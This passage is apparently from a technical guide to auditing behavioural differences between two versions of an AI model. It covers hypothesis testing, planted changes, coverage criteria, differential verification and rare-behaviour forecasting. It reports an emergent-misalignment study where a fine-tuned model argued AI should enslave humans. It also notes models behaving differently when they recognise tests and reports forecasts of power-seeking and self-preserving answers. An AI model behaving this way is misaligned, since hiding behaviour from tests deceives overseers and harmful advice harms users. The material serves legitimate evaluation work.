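Any large set of replies contains patterns that are due to chance. Suppose the two versions are identical, and each pair of replies is compared on 1,000 properties, with either version equally likely to score higher on each. In a sample of 20 pairs, one version or the other will score higher at least 15 times on about 41 of these properties. A language model asked to find differences could report any of the 41, and each would look convincing in those pairs. In 20 new pairs, the same version would score higher at least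 15 times on only about one of the 41.

An auditor therefore has to discover hypotheses on one set of prompts and confirm them on another. Pope and colleagues do this within groups of related prompts. A language model writes one hypothesis from up to 20 pairs of replies in a group. A second model receives the hypothesis and a single reply to a held-out prompt, without being told which version wrote the reply. It scores from 0 to 100 how well the reply fits the description of one version rather than the other, and a statistical test compares the two versions' scores. All replies to the same prompt stay in the same half of the data, because they are too similar to count as new evidence. The auditor should also settle the wording of each hypothesis before looking at the second set. If the results prompt a rewording, the reworded hypothesis needs a third set.

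Separate data still leave the problem of testing many hypotheses at once. The Bonferroni correction, which guards against even one false alarm, is strict for a search that may produce a hundred hypotheses. Researchers often control the false discovery rate instead, which is the average share of confirmed hypotheses that are false. Pope and colleagues use the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. With K hypotheses and a target rate q, it sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which

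p_(k) ≤ kq/K,

and confirms the first k hypotheses. Suppose there are 20 hypotheses, q is 5%, the four smallest p-values are 0.001, 0.004, 0.006 and 0.030, and the rest are above 0.05. The limits for the first four are 0.0025, 0.005, 0.0075 and 0.010, so the procedure confirms three. Bonferroni would confirm only the first.

Without such controls, most discoveries can be false. *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (Madras, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested several methods in which a language model looks for and reports patterns in another model's behaviour. The methods had false discovery rates of about 40% to 95%. They studied one model at a time, but a search for differences between two versions carries the same risk.

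Madras and colleagues then spent half of each method's budget on discovery and half on confirmation with new queries. They used a stricter procedure than Benjamini–Hochberg, because hypotheses about the same model are often related and the usual guarantee may then fail. It works with e-values, which are measures of evidence that average at most 1 when there is no real effect, like the stake in the betting test described earlier. A p-value can be converted into an e-value with

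E = κp^(κ−1),

where κ is a number between 0 and 1 chosen beforehand. The procedure sorts the e-values from largest to smallest and confirms the first k, where k is the largest number for which kE_(k)/K ≥ 1/q. With κ = 0.5, a p-value of 0.0001 becomes an e-value of 50. For 20 hypotheses and a target of 10%, kE_(k) has to reach 200, so four hypotheses with p-values of 0.0001 would just pass together, while three would all fail. Benjamini–Hochberg would confirm a single hypothesis with a p-value of 0.005.

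This brought the false discovery rate down to about the 10% target, but the methods made 36% fewer true discoveries on average for the same number of queries. Madras and colleagues recovered some of the loss with a method called DISCO, which alternates between proposing and testing hypotheses and does not need to know their number in advance. To keep the guarantee valid, the part of the program that chooses what to test next receives only a rough grade of the evidence so far, never the replies themselves.

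An auditor can check the whole procedure by running the search on two sets of replies from the old version. Any hypothesis the search confirms is then a false alarm.

The number of confirmed hypotheses is a poor measure of how much a model has changed, because it depends on the prompts used. On one set of prompts, Pope and colleagues confirmed 108 of 135 hypotheses about a model retrained on another model's reasoning, and 41 of 135 about a model given a narrower edit to its knowledge. On a different set, the order reversed, with about 25 of 50 confirmed for the retrained model and 37 of 50 for the edited one.

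### Turning a confirmed hypothesis into an input class

A hypothesis such as "the new version gives harmful advice more often" doesn't specify which inputs are affected. The 17 prompts on which the judge saw that difference are too few to show whether it is concentrated in, say, questions about money. To find out, the auditor can read those prompts, guess what they share, and write a rule that assigns inputs to a new class. For the reasons given earlier, the rule must depend only on the input, so the class could be "requests for financial advice" but not "requests that get harmful advice". The auditor then draws several hundred new inputs from the class and measures the difference there.

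Jiang and colleagues took this approach with five OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5. They looked for pairs of concepts, one in the prompt and one in the reply, that occurred together more often with each successive model. One pair consisted of requests for role-play and replies that treat objects as people. They generated 185 new role-play prompts, and a judge confirmed that the behaviour became more common over the generations, with GPT-5 showing it almost every time. An auditor who wants to know how common the behaviour is in real use could instead draw role-play requests from recorded conversations.

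The new class then joins the partition for later updates, and the auditor gives it a place in the order of priority.

### Planting changes to test the search

None of these methods measures what it has missed. Kempf and colleagues note that their accuracy and frequency figures describe only the hypotheses that a pipeline produced. A method's sensitivity is normally the share of real effects that it detects. Madras and colleagues point out that nobody can list all the real behaviours of a model, so this share cannot be calculated. The Good–Turing estimate does not solve this problem, because it covers only the kinds of difference that the judge can recognise.

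A partial check is to plant known changes and see whether the search finds them. Pope and colleagues instructed one copy of a Gemini model to adopt a persona and compared it with an unaltered copy. They did this four times for each of 36 personas, excluding the group of prompts written to test for that persona. In each of the 144 runs, at least one confirmed hypothesis described the persona correctly. On average, 65% of the 35 remaining groups of prompts produced such a hypothesis.

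This was a fairly easy test, because the researchers chose personas concrete enough to show in ordinary text and the instruction applied to every prompt. Both of Kempf and colleagues' pipelines missed another planted change, Gemma's assumption about gender, which showed in only a few situations.

An auditor should plant changes that vary in rarity. Without telling the person who runs the search, a colleague could add three instructions to the system prompt that affect one request in 10, 30 and 100 respectively. The rarest change that the search finds reliably shows roughly how rare a change it can detect. Finding all of 20 planted changes would show with 95% confidence that the search misses fewer than 14% of changes of that kind. This figure does not apply to other kinds of change, and the colleague can plant only changes that somebody has thought of.

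## Coverage guarantees that depend on program code

Software testing offers several guarantees about untested inputs. One of them, the theorem that proportional allocation never does worse than random sampling, requires no knowledge of how the system works. The guarantees below are stronger, but each depends on an assumption about how program code handles its inputs, which may not hold for a learned model.

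### One test for a whole class

A tester who tries a single input from each class relies on the uniformity hypothesis. For a program P and a class D, it states:

if P is correct on one input in D, then P is correct on every input in D.

If this holds for every class in a partition, one correct result per class proves that the program is correct on all inputs.

Goodenough and Gerhart (1975) proved a more general theorem in *Toward a theory of test data selection* about criteria, which are rules that decide which test sets are good enough. A criterion is reliable for a program if the test sets that satisfy it either all pass or all expose an error. It is valid if, whenever the program contains an error, at least one of those test sets exposes it. If a criterion is both reliable and valid, a single passing test set that satisfies it proves the program correct. If the program contained an error,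 at least one satisfying test set would expose it because the criterion is valid, and all the others would also fail because the criterion is reliable, so none could have passed.

To use the theorem, a tester has to know that the criterion is both reliable and valid. *Test Coverage and Adequacy* (1997), a survey of the field, reports that no computable criterion is both. It also credits Weyuker and Ostrand's *Theories of Program Testing and the Application of Revealing Subdomains* (1980) with showing that every criterion has at least one of the two properties for any given program. If a criterion is not valid, the program has an error that every satisfying test set misses, so all of those test sets pass and the criterion counts as reliable. Weyuker and Ostrand proposed looking at individual classes instead. They call a class revealing if one incorrect result in it means that every result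 in it is incorrect, which is logically the same as the uniformity hypothesis.

Bernot (1992), in *A Theory of Test Selection from Formal Specifications*, argues that testers usually leave such hypotheses unstated and should make them explicit. A test set T means little without a set of hypotheses H about the program and an oracle O that judges the results. Together they should satisfy

H + success of T according to O ⇔ the program is correct.

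Stronger hypotheses about a program allow smaller test sets. A tester who assumes that the program is correct needs no tests, while one who assumes very little has to try every input. An auditor can apply the same reasoning to two versions of a program by asking which hypotheses would justify concluding that they agree if all the tests pass. If the tests pass and the versions later turn out to differ, at least one hypothesis was false.

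For language models, the uniformity hypothesis fails even in very narrow classes. In *Antidote or Placebo?*, Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) studied models with up to 7 billion parameters, some of which they had trained to label texts. In one experiment, they generated 10,000 variants of 1,000 texts by substituting synonyms, changing tenses and repeating words. The label changed for 1,589 of the variants. In another example, a model judged whether two questions were equivalent. Misspelling "How" as "Htow" left its answer unchanged, but misspelling "medicine" as "medicwne" reversed it. A synonym can alter the meaning of a sentence, so some of the label changes may have been justified. Even so, an auditor could hardly define a narrower class than the rewordings of one sentence, and testing one rewording did not establish the result for the others.

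A differential audit needs a slightly different hypothesis: if the two versions agree on one input in a class, they agree on all of them. Suppose there are two possible labels and both versions give the same one to the original sentence. If each version changes its label on 15.9% of the rewordings, independently of the other, they will disagree on 2 × 0.159 × 0.841, or 27%, of the rewordings. Related versions probably change their labels on many of the same rewordings, so the real figure should be lower, but it is not guaranteed to be zero. Restricting the hypothesis to inputs that the old version answers consistently does not make it reliable, since Ma and colleagues found many negative flips among those too. Testing one input from a class therefore gives only a very poor estimate of the difference rate.

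### Skipping tests that never run the changed code

Large programs can have regression suites that take days to run. Rothermel and Harrold (1997), in *A Safe, Efficient Regression Test Selection Technique*, described how to leave out some of the tests without missing any fault that the full suite would expose. The tester records which parts of the old program each test runs, compares the code of the two versions, and selects every test that reaches a changed or deleted part. The guarantee for the remaining tests is:

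if a deterministic test never reaches changed code, it gives the same result in the new version as in the old one.

A test that never runs the edited code provably gives the same result in both versions. Both start with the same data and carry out the same instructions, so they have the same data after every step. This requires that everything outside the program, such as its databases and libraries, also stays the same. If a programmer edits only the function that calculates refunds, and 900 of 1,000 tests never call it, those 900 don't need to be run again.

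In a neural network, a typical layer computes σ(Wx + b), where x is the list of numbers from the previous layer, W and b are weights, and σ is a simple function. If training adds ΔW to the weights, the sum inside the brackets changes by ΔWx, which is zero only for special values of x. With LoRA, the fine-tuning method mentioned earlier, ΔW is the product BA of two thin matrices, so the sum stays the same for any x with Ax = 0, but real inputs are unlikely to produce such values exactly. Usman, Sun and colleagues (2022) point out in *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* that every test exercises almost every neuron, and that behaviour changes because the neurons' output values change. The selection rule remains safe for a network whose weights have changed, but it selects every test.

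Mixture-of-experts models are a partial exception. They contain many alternative blocks of weights, called experts, and use only a few of them for each token. If an update altered only one expert, an input that never used it would produce the same probabilities as before, apart from numerical noise. But few long inputs would leave it unused. If a layer has 128 experts and picks 8 at random for each token, the probability that a token doesn't use the altered expert is 120/128, and the probability that none of 100 tokens use it is (120/128)^100, or about 0.2%. Real models do not choose experts at random, so an auditor would have to record which experts each input uses.

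### Narrow training with distant effects

An auditor cannot safely assume that a weight update has negligible effects on inputs unrelated to the new training data. Research on emergent misalignment has found that training a model on a narrow task can make it misbehave in many other situations.

Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests with answers that contained undisclosed security holes. In conversations unrelated to programming, the resulting model sometimes argued that AI should enslave humans, or gave dangerous advice. It gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time on a selected set of questions, while the original model almost never did. The effect disappeared when the users in the training data asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as a computer security class. Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025),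 in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, produced the same kind of effect in a model with only 0.5 billion parameters. They also produced it with a single LoRA add-on of rank 1, the lowest possible, so even a very restricted change to the weights can affect behaviour unrelated to the training task.

The 20% figure comes from questions chosen to bring out the effect. The effect can be much rarer on ordinary prompts, as was the harmful advice that Kempf and colleagues' pipeline detected in their fine-tuned Qwen. The training data in these experiments were also harmful, so other narrow updates may not spread in this way. Still, the results show that an auditor cannot exempt a class of inputs just because it is unrelated to the training data. If developers fine-tune the shop's assistant on refund conversations, the audit still has to include account security.

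### Changes to filters, tools and routing

Safe test selection still works for the parts of an AI system that are ordinary code. Suppose the model and its prompt stay the same, and the developers change only the filter that checks each draft reply before the customer sees it. Let z be the draft that the model writes in response to input x, and let f_old and f_new be the two filters. For any set A of possible replies,

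|π_new(A | x) − π_old(A | x)| ≤ Pr(f_old(z) ≠ f_new(z)).

Switching from one filter to the other can change the probability of any kind of reply by no more than the probability that the two filters treat a draft differently. If the shop has saved 10,000 drafts, the auditor can run both filters on them without calling the model. If the filters treat 40 drafts differently, the auditor needs to read only those 40. The saved drafts are still a sample, so they give only an estimate of how often the filters will differ on future drafts, with the usual sampling error.

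The same reasoning applies to tools. A change to the code of the shop's refund calculator can affect only conversations in which the assistant calls it, and only after the first call. If the assistant calls it in 3% of conversations, the change can alter at most about 3% of them. However, one recorded conversation without a call does not show that the change cannot affect a request, because the model might call the tool the next time it receives the same message.

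Adding a tool is different from changing the code behind one, because the operator normally has to describe the new tool in the text that the model reads before every conversation, and that description can influence any reply. Anthropic's instruction to Claude Code to be less verbose was also in this kind of text, so it applied to every programming request.

Some systems have a router, a program that sends easy requests to a cheaper model. If only the router changes, the auditor can run the old and new routers on recorded requests and test only the requests that now go to a different model. All these exemptions assume that nothing else has changed. A customer of a hosted model would have to check this with the difference tests described earlier, which can miss small changes.

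### Covering every combination of a few factors

A covering array of strength t is a set of tests in which every combination of values of any t factors occurs at least once. Its guarantee is:

if particular values of at most t factors always trigger a fault, whatever the values of the other factors, then at least one test in the array triggers it.

The guarantee requires that the tester has listed all the relevant factors and their values, and that the triggering combination causes the fault every time.

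Suppose the program that approves refunds for the shop takes four yes-or-no facts into account. There are 2⁴ = 16 combinations, but five tests cover every pair of values:

| Test | Customer signed in | Order shipped | Paid by gift card | Discount code used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | no | no | no |
| 2 | no | yes | yes | yes |
| 3 | yes | no | yes | yes |
| 4 | yes | yes | no | yes |
| 5 | yes | yes | yes | no |

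For any two factors, the first test has "no" for both. Two of the other tests have "no" for just one of them, and the remaining two have "yes" for both. If the program miscalculates every refund on a gift-card order with a discount code, tests 2 and 3 will reveal it. But none of the five would reveal a fault that occurs only when the customer is not signed in, the order has not shipped and the payment was by gift card, because that fault depends on three factors.

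The saving grows quickly with the number of factors. Ten yes-or-no factors have 1,024 combinations, but six tests can cover all pairs and twelve can cover all triples. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004), in *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, looked at reported failures in several kinds of software, including medical devices and a web browser, and found that combinations of at most six factors had triggered them. This makes t = 6 a reasonable choice for similar programs, but the finding is empirical and doesn't guarantee that six is large enough.

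Free text has no complete list of factors. A refund request can vary in tone, spelling, sentence order, the language of a quoted email and countless other ways, any of which might affect a model's reply. Treating each word position as a factor would give a definite list, but would require an impractical number of tests. With 10,000 possible words in each position, covering every pair of words for just two positions would take 10,000², or 100 million, tests.

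One way around this is to let a model find the factors. *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2026) describes Input Domain Coverage, which uses a neural network to summarise each input as a short list of features and then measures how many combinations of those features the tests include. The paper reports that this measure correlates strongly with fault detection. But the guarantee covers only faults that depend on the features the network has learned, and nobody can list the features it has left out.

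The other premise fails too, because a language model may mishandle a combination only sometimes. Suppose the new version gets 20% of requests wrong when they involve both a gift card and a discount code. The array above includes that pair twice, so it would have a 36% chance (1 − 0.8²) of revealing the fault. To have a 95% chance, the auditor would need 14 requests with that pair. A covering array is still a good way to choose the state of the order, the customer's account settings and which tools are available. The auditor can then replay many differently worded requests for each combination and treat the results as samples.

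### What code coverage measures

Structural coverage is the share of a program's parts that a test set runs. With 100% statement coverage, every statement has run at least once. With 100% branch coverage, every decision has gone each way at least once. Neither guarantees that the program is correct, because code that works on one input can fail on another. For example, a statement that divides a customer's total spending by their number of orders can pass a hundred tests and still crash for a customer with no orders.

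Stricter criteria test how a program makes its decisions. Guidance for aircraft software recommends modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) for the most critical programs. It requires tests to show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome on its own. Sun, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Testing Deep Neural Networks*, give the example of the decision "(a > 3 or b = 0) and c ≠ 4":

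| Test | a > 3 | b = 0 | c ≠ 4 | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | false | true | false | false |
| 2 | true | false | true | true |
| 3 | false | false | true | false |
| 4 | false | true | true | true |

The first two tests already make every condition, and the decision, both true and false. But they change all three conditions at once, so they don't show which one affects the decision. The decision also changes between tests 2 and 3, which differ only in the first condition, between tests 3 and 4, which differ only in the second, and between tests 1 and 4, which differ only in the third.

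Even for ordinary programs, high coverage is a weak sign that a test suite will find faults. For *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness* (2014), Inozemtseva and Holmes generated 31,000 test suites for five large Java programs and counted how many artificial faults each suite detected. Larger suites had higher coverage and found more faults, but among suites of the same size, the correlation between coverage and fault detection was only low to moderate. Low coverage is more informative because it identifies code that no test has run.

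### Neuron coverage

Researchers have tried to carry structural coverage over to neural networks. In 2017, a testing tool called DeepXplore introduced neuron coverage, which treats neurons somewhat like statements. If a_n(x) is the output of neuron n on input x, the coverage of a test set T is

NC(T) = (number of neurons n for which a_n(x) > t for some x in T)/(number of all neurons),

where t is a threshold that the tester chooses. To apply this to language models, Ren and colleagues first average each neuron's output over all the tokens in an input. A neuron that responds strongly to one word in a long text may therefore not count as covered.

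Neuron coverage depends largely on the threshold above which a neuron counts as active. Usman and colleagues measured the coverage of ResNet20, a network that recognises objects in photographs, using its standard test set. Coverage was 100% with a threshold of 0, 99.2% with 0.5 and 14.0% with 0.75. The tester chooses this threshold, whereas a statement in conventional code has either run or not. Sun and colleagues note that a few inputs can be enough for full neuron coverage, and that a network's flow of control does not represent what it has learned.

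Later criteria use finer divisions. K-multisection coverage divides each neuron's range during training into k sections and counts how many of them the tests reach. Boundary coverage counts how often the tests push neurons outside that range. Sun and colleagues adapted MC/DC to networks by looking for pairs of inputs between which only one neuron in a layer changes sign and causes a neuron in the next layer to change sign. These criteria are harder to satisfy, but a tester also needs evidence that satisfying them helps to find faults.

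Chen, Yan and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Neural Network Test Coverage*, showed why early evidence for coverage measures was misleading. Earlier researchers had added adversarial inputs, which are altered to fool the network, to an ordinary test set. Coverage rose, and they concluded that it reflected the test set's ability to find errors. But the test set had also doubled in size. On ResNet20, the k-multisection coverage of 5,000 ordinary images was 58.5%. Adding 5,000 adversarial images raised it to 63.8%, but adding 5,000 more ordinary images raised it to 64.5%. Across nine combinations of network and dataset, structural coverage was generally at most weakly correlated with the share of error-revealing inputs in test sets of equal size. A different measure, based on how unusual an input is compared with the training data, did better on more than half of the combinations.

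Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues (2021), in *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks through Test Case Diversity*, reached a similar conclusion with natural images. They counted similar mistakes as one fault and found no correlation between coverage and the number of faults. However, the number of faults did correlate with a measure of the images' diversity. To calculate this measure, they represented each image as a list of features, put the lists in the rows of a matrix V, and took the determinant of VVᵀ, which is larger when the rows point in more varied directions. This doesn't require running the network under test, so an auditor could use such a score to choose inputs before calling either version, though the evidence comes from image classifiers.

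### Evidence from language models

Ren and colleagues tested seven coverage criteria on language models. To separate the effect of errors from the effect of adding inputs, they started with 5,000 texts that a model labelled correctly and made two sets of altered copies. In one set, the edits left the model's label unchanged. In the other, they changed it. The researchers then measured how much coverage each set added to the original 5,000 texts. These are some of the results for decoder-only models, the group that includes Llama 2:

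| Criterion | Added by edits that left the label unchanged | Added by edits that changed the label |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage, threshold 0.75 | 1.9 points | 4.1 points |
| K-multisection coverage, k = 100 | 3.8 points | 4.2 points |
| Boundary coverage | 21.6 points | 22.1 points |

Across all models and criteria, the erroneous inputs added only 0.32 percentage points more coverage than the harmless ones, or 0.28 by another figure in the same study. Many of the individual differences were statistically significant, so the effect is probably real, but it is far too small for an auditor to judge from coverage whether a test set exposes errors.

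Coverage was a better indicator of variety. Ren and colleagues compared the original texts with sets built by making many small edits to a few of them. In 26 of 33 comparisons on classification tasks, the sets' coverage followed the expected order. Coverage also rose in 30 of 33 comparisons when a test set included a second category of text instead of more from the same category. An auditor with access to a model's internals could use a sudden stop in new coverage as a hint that the latest inputs are too similar to earlier ones.

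Kim and colleagues question the assumption behind the first of these comparisons. Edited copies may look repetitive to a person and still produce varied activity inside a network, so it is uncertain whether the original set produces more diverse activity. They also reject the idea that a better test set must have higher coverage, because a set of only rare edge cases may expose many faults while covering little of the network's ordinary behaviour.

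The main target of Kim and colleagues is Neural Coverage (NLC), a prominent criterion from 2023. It adds up the absolute covariances between neurons' outputs, so it rises when those outputs are more spread out. For a single neuron, NLC is the variance of its outputs. Two tests with outputs of +10 and −10 give a variance of 100. Adding two more, with outputs of +5 and −5, lowers it to 62.5, so coverage can drop when a tester adds tests. NLC's creators proposed ignoring any test that lowers the score, but then the result depends on the order of the tests. The final score is 62.5 if the tester runs +5 and −5 first, and 100 if they run +10 and −10 first. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, changing the order lowered coverage by up to 10.42%. NLC also has no maximum, so testers cannot use it to decide when to stop.

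Coverage may still help to generate test inputs. When Ren and colleagues kept the altered texts that increased coverage on three combined criteria and altered them further, the share of variants that changed a model's label rose from 15.9% to 20.5%. With basic neuron coverage alone, the share was 16.0%. The combined search took about 265 seconds, but they give no time for the random method, so it is unclear whether running the random method for the same time would have found as many errors.

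None of these experiments compared two versions of a model. A test set could activate every neuron in both versions without including an input on which they differ. Measuring neuron coverage also requires access to the model's internals, which customers of a hosted model do not have. Kim and colleagues make one suggestion relevant to updates, which is to include inputs altered just enough to bring a network close to changing its answer, because further training may change that answer. The auditor can add these as a separate class, alongside inputs that the old version handles with confidence.

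### Proving a bound on the difference between two networks

For small networks, a computer can sometimes prove a limit on the difference between two versions for every input in a region. This is differential verification. Given an old network f, a new network f′ and a region X of possible inputs, the aim is to prove that

|f′(x) − f(x)| ≤ ε for every x in X.

Unlike a sampling bound, this result has no exceptions inside the region and does not depend on how often each input occurs.

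*ReluDiff* (Paulsen, Wang and Wang, 2020) calculates limits on how much the outputs of two networks can differ when the networks have the same structure but different weights, such as a network and a copy with rounded weights. The networks use the function ReLU(u) = max(0, u), which replaces negative numbers with zero. ReluDiff tracks the difference between matching neurons through every layer, which gives much tighter limits than calculating each network's output range separately and subtracting one from the other.

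A two-layer network with one neuron per layer shows why. The input x can be any number from 0 to 10. The old weights are 1.04 and 3.1, and the new version rounds them to 1 and 3. No value is negative, so ReLU has no effect.

1. After the first layer, the old neuron's value h is 1.04x, which lies between 0 and 10.4. The new neuron's value h′ is x. Their difference, h′ − h = −0.04x, lies between −0.4 and 0.
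2. In the second layer, the difference is 3h′ − 3.1h, which equals 3(h′ − h) − 0.1h. The first term lies between −1.2 and 0, and the second between −1.04 and 0.
3. The outputs therefore differ by at most 2.24.

If the auditor calculated the two ranges separately, the old output would lie between 0 and 32.24 and the new one between 0 and 30. Subtracting the old range from the new would give a range of −32.24 to 30 for the difference, because this calculation does not account for both networks receiving the same x.

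In a larger network, the limits become looser with each layer. The method then divides the input region into smaller parts and analyses each one, but the number of parts can grow very quickly. The method can fail to prove the bound even when the networks differ by no more than ε, because the calculated limits can be too loose.

For a classifier, such a bound can rule out a change of label on some inputs. Suppose each class's score changes by at most ε. If the old version's highest score is more than 2ε above the second highest, the new version must choose the same class. An auditor could then focus testing on inputs where the gap is 2ε or less.

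ReluDiff was tested on networks for aircraft collision avoidance, handwritten digit recognition and human movement recognition, with hundreds to thousands of neurons. A successor, NeuroDiff, uses tighter approximations. In *Revisiting Differential Verification*, Teuber, Kern and colleagues (2024) extended the approach to networks with some weights removed, including small ones that classify particle jets at CERN. They proved that networks agreed on inputs where one was sufficiently confident, so a guarantee can cover much larger regions than the immediate surroundings of a few chosen examples.

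Language models are far larger than this, with billions of weights. Besides applying simple functions like ReLU, they multiply together values that depend on the input, which makes the limits grow faster. A bound would also weaken over a long reply. If it guaranteed that no logit changes by more than 0.01, the probability of each token at temperature 1 could still change by a factor of up to exp(0.02), or about 1.02. Over 500 tokens, these factors could multiply to exp(10), so the probability of the whole reply could change about 22,000-fold without violating the bound.

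Differential verification is therefore practical only for small numerical components of an AI system. If the shop uses a small network to calculate a fraud score from five numbers, such as order value and account age, an auditor may be able to prove that an update never changes the score by more than a stated amount. The auditor still has to use sampling to test the assistant that reads the customer's message.

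## Differences that do not show in the sampled outputs

Except for proofs about small networks, every comparison of outputs covers a finite number of inputs. Suppose an auditor has sent m prompts to both versions. Pick any other prompt x*, and imagine a policy π′ with

π′(y | x) = π_old(y | x) for every x except x*,

and entirely different replies to x*. On all m prompts, π′ and π_old behave identically. Extra runs of those prompts don't help. Nor does choosing each prompt after reading the earlier replies, because both policies would lead the auditor through the same prompts. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible prompts of 1,000 tokens, so there will always be an x*. Any conclusion about it rests on an assumption.

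Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, calculates how wrong an auditor can be. Suppose a system may or may not fail on a certain kind of input, which makes up a share ε of the tests and a larger share δ of real use. With m random tests, the auditor encounters none of these inputs with probability (1 − ε)^m. However the auditor estimates the failure rate in use, the expected error in the worse of the two cases is at least

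(δL/4) × (1 − ε)^m,

where L is the difference in harm between this kind of input and all others, on a scale from 0 to 1. One of Srivastava's examples is a self-driving car tested mostly in dry weather and sold to somebody in a snowy region. If snow falls on one test drive in 10,000 but on half of the customer's drives, and L is 1, then after 1,000 test drives the error can still be 11 percentage points.

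Reading the system's full description would not always reveal whether two versions behave differently, at least for agents that run programs. Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, consider an agent that runs a harmless program and, if that program finishes, runs a dangerous one. Suppose the old version stops after the harmless program. The two versions then differ on exactly the inputs for which the harmless program finishes, and no algorithm can determine whether a program finishes for every program and input. Limits on memory and running time make the question answerable in principle, but Franco and Gershenson show that it remains intractable in general.

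### Assumptions an auditor can defend

An auditor can't avoid assumptions, but can state them and collect evidence for each.

| Assumption | What it allows | Possible evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Future inputs resemble the tests | Limits on the difference rate, such as 3/n after n clean tests | Tests drawn from recent use; monitoring after release |
| The update can affect only certain inputs | Exempting the others | Inspection of the changed code (not available for retrained weights) |
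| Risk rises regularly towards the most dangerous prompts | Forecasts of behaviour that never appeared in the tests | Forecasts checked against a larger set of prompts |
| Both versions treat tests like real use | Applying the test results to real use | Replayed conversations; searches for signs that a version recognises tests |
| Nobody has hidden a change | Relying on a search that found nothing | Records of the training data and of who could alter the weights |

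Theory shows that auditors cannot find some deliberately hidden changes through queries alone, so evidence that nobody has made such a change has to come from outside the tests.

### Why a real difference can stay out of sight

Some behaviour is too rare to appear in the sample, such as the address revealed in one conversation in a million in the earlier example. More tests of the same kind would eventually find it.

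Other behaviour is common, but only on inputs that the tests leave out. The shop's assistant might get every refund wrong in Portuguese when all the test conversations are in English and Spanish. Ten conversations in Portuguese would probably be enough to reveal the fault, but a million more in English and Spanish would not. The search pipelines that missed Gemma's assumption about gender had the same problem, because few of their prompts triggered it.

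A version may also behave differently when it classifies an input as a test. The auditor may then use the right prompts and still get unrepresentative replies. Using more prompts, or more varied ones, will help only if they also look more like real use. Models easily recognise conventional tests, which is a reason to prefer replaying inputs from real use.

If a difference is discovered only after release, the auditor can work out why the tests missed it by replaying the affected conversations. If the behaviour reappears and the tests included similar inputs, it was probably too rare to show up in the sample. If it reappears but the tests included no similar inputs, the tests didn't cover that kind of case. If it doesn't reappear even after many runs, the version may have detected the replay, or the replay may have simulated the live system inaccurately.

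### Forecasting behaviour too rare for the sample

When a behaviour occurs in far fewer than 1 in n replies, a sample of n replies will almost always contain no examples of it. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) points out that such a sample cannot distinguish a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ from one of 10⁻²⁰. A service with a billion requests a day would have an incident every ten days at the first rate and practically never at the second.

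Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, get more information from each prompt by estimating its elicitation probability p, which is the probability that a reply to it shows the behaviour. A prompt that the model refuses 999 times out of 1,000 looks safe in a single run, but its p is 0.001. The forecast then takes five steps:

1. Estimate p for each of m test prompts, either from many replies or, for one specific harmful reply, from the model's token probabilities.
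2. Convert each p into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores, and note for each the share S of test prompts that score at least as high.
4. Fit a straight line, ln S = aψ + b, to these ten points.
5. Extend the line to S = 1/n. The score at that point is the forecast for the most dangerous of n prompts in real use.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima such as record floods. Under fairly general conditions, the top end of a distribution takes one of three shapes, and Jones and colleagues assume the one that makes this line straight.

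In an invented example, an auditor tests 1,000 prompts, and the fitted line gives a p of 0.01% for the most dangerous prompt in 100 and 0.1% for the most dangerous in 1,000. This means −ln p has fallen by a quarter, from 9.21 to 6.91. If the line holds, it would fall by a quarter of its current value with each further tenfold increase in the number of prompts.

| Number of prompts | −ln p | p for the most dangerous prompt |
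|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.21 | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 6.91 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 5.18 | 0.6% |
| 100,000 | 3.89 | 2.1% |
| 1,000,000 | 2.91 | 5.4% |

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for help with 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A language model wrote 100,000 prompts for each substance. The researchers used 100 to 1,000 of these to forecast the highest p among 10,000 to 90,000 others, and 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten. When they used 900 prompts to forecast for 90,000, 86% were that close. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, so some misses must have been very large. The method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

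Most of these tests used the probability of one exact harmful sentence. When the researchers instead sampled replies and counted any that contained a telling keyword, their forecasts were off by a factor of only about 1.5 on average. But they drew at most 500 replies per prompt, so they could hardly measure a p below 0.2%, and very low probabilities are the hardest to forecast.

They also forecast how strongly the most harmful of many system prompts would push a model towards power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions. The average error was 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for the bell curve. The errors rose to 14 and 18 points respectively when no test prompt had made the misaligned answer the more likely one. Developers most need a forecast in those cases.

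A behaviour can also become likely over many prompts even if no single prompt is likely to trigger it. If each of 100,000 prompts has a one in 100,000 chance of producing a harmful reply, the chance of at least one harmful reply is 63%. Jones and colleagues also forecast this combined risk, and their forecasts from 1,000 prompts had an average error of 1.3 orders of magnitude.

An auditor can make forecasts for both versions from the same prompts. Either forecast can easily be off by a factor of ten, so a rise from 0.1% to 0.3% is no evidence of a change, though a rise from 0.001% to 1% would be worth investigating. The method assumes that the tests and real use draw on the same kinds of prompt, so it addresses rarity but not the other two problems. Each forecast also depends on ten points, and the researchers checked forecasts over at most three orders of magnitude, while going from 1,000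 tests to a billion requests spans six.

Later work extends the approach. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses 30% of 7,725 prompts, made by rewording 309 queries, to make the forecast and the other 70% to check it. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) describes training agents so that their results on a small set of tasks better forecast their worst case on a large set.

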